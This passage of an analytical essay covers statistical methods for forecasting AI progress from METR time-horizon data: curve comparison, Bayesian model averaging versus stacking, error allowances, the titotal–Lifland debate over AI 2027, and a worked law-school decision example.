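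The prior has to come from outside the 11 data points. A forecaster who gives a faster curve prior odds of 4 to 1 because they noticed a recent speedup in METR's data is counting the same evidence twice.

Counting effective points is also only a shortcut. If an error raises every measured horizon by the same factor, a curve that is too high throughout can appear to fit, but a wrong slope will still show. Readers should therefore look at the pattern of the misses as well as their size.

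### When many curves fit

If two curves fit equally well, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the data leave the prior odds unchanged. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* reports such a case in METR's newer data. The post uses a statistical model, of a kind used to score tests, that gives each AI an ability and each task a difficulty. It compares four curves for the growth of ability: a straight line, a quadratic, a power law and an S-curve. All four predicted left-out results about equally well, and adding data from older AIs did not separate them.

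The curves' forecasts differed widely. The straight line, which represents exponential growth in horizons, reaches a 125-year horizon between June 2031 and October 2033, with 95% probability. The quadratic reaches it between July 2028 and March 2032, and the S-curve almost never does. "Your priors rule here," the author concluded. The influence of priors was even clearer with a fifth curve, which reaches infinity on a finite date, as AI 2027's does. The data hardly changed the author's initial guess about that date.

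A close fit is weaker evidence for a flexible model than for a rigid one, because Bayes' rule averages the likelihood over all the parameter values that the modeller considered plausible beforehand. Suppose curve A belongs to a family that could equally well have produced 20 clearly different histories, only one of which resembles the real one. Its average likelihood is then about a twentieth of its best. In the example above, if the data points are independent, this reduces A's advantage over a rigid curve B from 5,000:1 to about 270:1. With three effective points, B is ahead by about 2:1.

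A model can fit past data closely and still forecast badly. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, February 2026) fitted an S-curve to METR's horizons for 15 leading models. The S-curve had a mean squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. It put the start of the slowdown in June 2025, and an S-curve is halfway to its ceiling when growth starts to slow. The best horizons in mid-2025 were between about 1.5 and 2.3 hours, so the ceiling had to be roughly three to five hours. Claude Opus 4.6, released the same month as the paper, had an estimated horizon of 12 hours, and Claude Mythos Preview soon reached at least 16.

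The comparison of errors was also uneven, as Ge and colleagues acknowledged. METR's line minimizes errors in the logarithms of the horizons, while Ge and colleagues' score uses errors in the horizons themselves. On that score, a 10% miss on a two-hour task horizon counts as much as a 100% miss on a 12-minute one, so the few longest horizons decide the result. The researchers described the S-curve as a plausible alternative and said they wanted to show how fragile exponential forecasts are. They showed that more than one curve fitted the data available then, but their own turned out to be more fragile than the exponential.

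They also proposed a model that multiplies one S-curve for basic ability by another for reasoning. A series of such curves can look exponential as long as new breakthroughs keep occurring. Their model stayed close to METR's trend until July 2026, so measurements before then could not have distinguished it from that trend.

### Averaging models and allowing for error

When several models remain plausible, a forecaster can average their probabilities. In the reanalysis of METR's data, the straight line gives almost no chance of a 125-year horizon by the end of 2029, and the quadratic gives about 50%. The average is about 25% if the two models get equal weight, 5% if the straight line gets 10 times as much weight as the quadratic, and 45% if the quadratic gets 10 times as much as the straight line.

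Bayesian model averaging weights each model by its posterior probability. This works well if one of the candidates is true, which statisticians call the M-closed case. *A Bayes interpretation of stacking for M-complete and M-open settings* (2016) defines a problem as M-open if a true process exists but nobody can specify it. AI progress is almost certainly M-open, since nobody thinks a two- or three-parameter curve is the exact law behind it.

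Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2017), in *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions*, consider Bayesian model averaging flawed in M-open problems. *Stacking-Based Weighting for Large Language Bayes in M-Open Settings* (2026) explains one reason, which is that it can put nearly all the weight on a few candidates. In the example with 11 independent points, curve A is 5,000 times as probable as B. With 22 points and the same average misses, A would be 28 million times as probable, but it might still be wrong about the future. Yao and colleagues recommend stacking, which weights the models so that their combination best predicts each data point from the others. Two imperfect curves can then both keep substantial weight if they make different mistakes. Korenblit used stacking to compare the bent and straight lines.

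With so few data points, however, any estimated weights are unreliable. Economists have found that a simple average of forecasts often beats a carefully weighted one, a result that *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than 50 years of research, calls the forecast combination puzzle. The usual explanation is that estimating the weights introduces errors. *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) reports that when the best weights are nearly equal, these errors reduce accuracy more than weighting improves it. *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) adds that two sets of weights must differ by a surprising amount before the difference in accuracy is meaningful.

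For AI timelines, it is sensible to start with roughly equal weights for each model and change them only for a clear reason, such as a bug or a failure on new data. This advice comes from fields where researchers can score many forecasts, so it may not fully apply here. If the list of models includes three versions of the superexponential curve, equal weighting gives that curve triple weight, so it is better to group similar curves first and divide one share among them.

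Averaging does not help if all the models share a mistake. For that, a forecaster can set aside an explicit allowance e:

P = (1 − e) × P_models + e × P_other

P_models is the average probability from the models, and P_other is the probability the forecaster would give if none of them could be trusted. If P_models is 25%, P_other is 10%, and the forecaster allows a 20% chance that none of the models can be trusted, the combined probability is 22%.

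AI 2027 gives some idea of how large the allowance may need to be. Corrections to its time-horizon simulation cut the estimated chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%. If P_other was 10%, a forecaster using the uncorrected model would have needed an allowance of about 56% to get 30%. This calculation uses hindsight, and one case cannot set a general rule, but an allowance of 5% or 10% would clearly have been too small.

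The allowance should reflect specific ways the models could fail. One AI safety researcher, commenting on the forecasters' reply to titotal, gave more than a 50% chance that superintelligence will require at least one more breakthrough. None of the curves includes a wait for a breakthrough, and the length of that wait would be very uncertain. Lifland also expected the factors missing from his model to delay the date more often than bring it forward. But the largest error in Cotra's biological anchors forecast had made the date too late, so an allowance should add probability to both earlier and later dates.

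### Whether to act on a weak model

Even after these adjustments, people disagree about whether to base decisions on such a model. titotal had seen people make life choices because of AI 2027, and objected to this most strongly. In titotal's view, precise yearly forecasts built on weak evidence make people overconfident, then leave them unprepared when events turn out stranger than they imagined. titotal therefore declined to offer a rival model and advised people to make plans that hold up under extreme uncertainty.

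Lifland answered that people cannot avoid assuming some timeline. People who ignore AI when choosing a career act as if it were far away, and those who avoid every long commitment act as if it might be close. He thinks an explicit model, adjusted by judgement, is better evidence than judgement alone, and he has found his newer models far better than his earlier guesses. The forecasters compare their work to American military war games about a conflict over Taiwan, which planners learn from even though nobody expects them to predict a war precisely.

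Lifland is right that every choice implies something about timelines, but a weak model may not improve the choice, because people may trust its numbers more than they should. Charts and simulations can encourage this, and the forecasters have since added a warning that their forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement. But titotal's evidence that the model made people overconfident is anecdotal, and Lifland's view that modelling improved his forecasts is his own assessment. To settle the question, someone would have to score forecasts made with and without such models.

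The two sides agree on more than the tone of their dispute suggests. Both accept that many curves fit METR's data, and the forecasters said titotal's six-curve comparison would suit their own blog. They also conceded that their simulation somewhat understated the uncertainty. Both recommend robust plans, though the forecasters add that a risky choice is sometimes right.

They disagree about what a plan should be robust to. Lifland points out that "extreme uncertainty" could mean an equal chance of AGI in each of the next 1,000 years, or giving at least some weight to the views of AI company staff who expect it soon. These two interpretations lead to very different plans, so he thinks people need numbers even when they are very unsure. The forecasters think a robust plan has to work if AGI arrives within a few years.

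Lifland uses the decision to enter law school as an example. The degree costs a lot at the start and pays off over a whole career, so it is worth less if AGI comes soon. He would have the student estimate the chance that AGI arrives during the years of study. A student who puts it at 10% might reasonably decide to go anyway.

Some invented figures show when the forecast matters. Suppose the degree costs $300,000 in fees and lost pay, then adds $40,000 a year to the student's income for 30 years, or $1.2 million in total. If AI makes the degree worthless by graduation, the student loses the whole $300,000. Ignoring interest and less extreme outcomes, the degree pays on average if the chance of AI making it worthless is below 75%.

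Even a student who assumed that a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 would make law degrees worthless would still gain on average from getting one, under both versions of the AI 2027 simulation. The average gain is $240,000 if the chance of such a coder is 55%, as in the original version, and $540,000 if it is 30%, as in the corrected one. The assumption is doubtful, because an AI that can write software does not necessarily replace lawyers.

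titotal's advice draws attention to the possible loss. At 55%, the student would more likely than not lose $300,000, which could be ruinous if it were borrowed money. titotal did not discuss law school, but the same advice also counts against giving up a place because of one model's date, since that could be a costly mistake if the model is wrong. A scholarship or a cheaper school would reduce the loss in the bad case while keeping most of the gain in the good one.

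If the degree adds only $500,000 over a career, the decision depends on the forecast. The student should then go to law school only if the chance of losing everything is below 40%, which means declining under the original simulation but going under the corrected one. When plausible models fall on both sides of the break-even point, the student has good reason to look for an option that is easy to reverse, such as deferring the place for a year.
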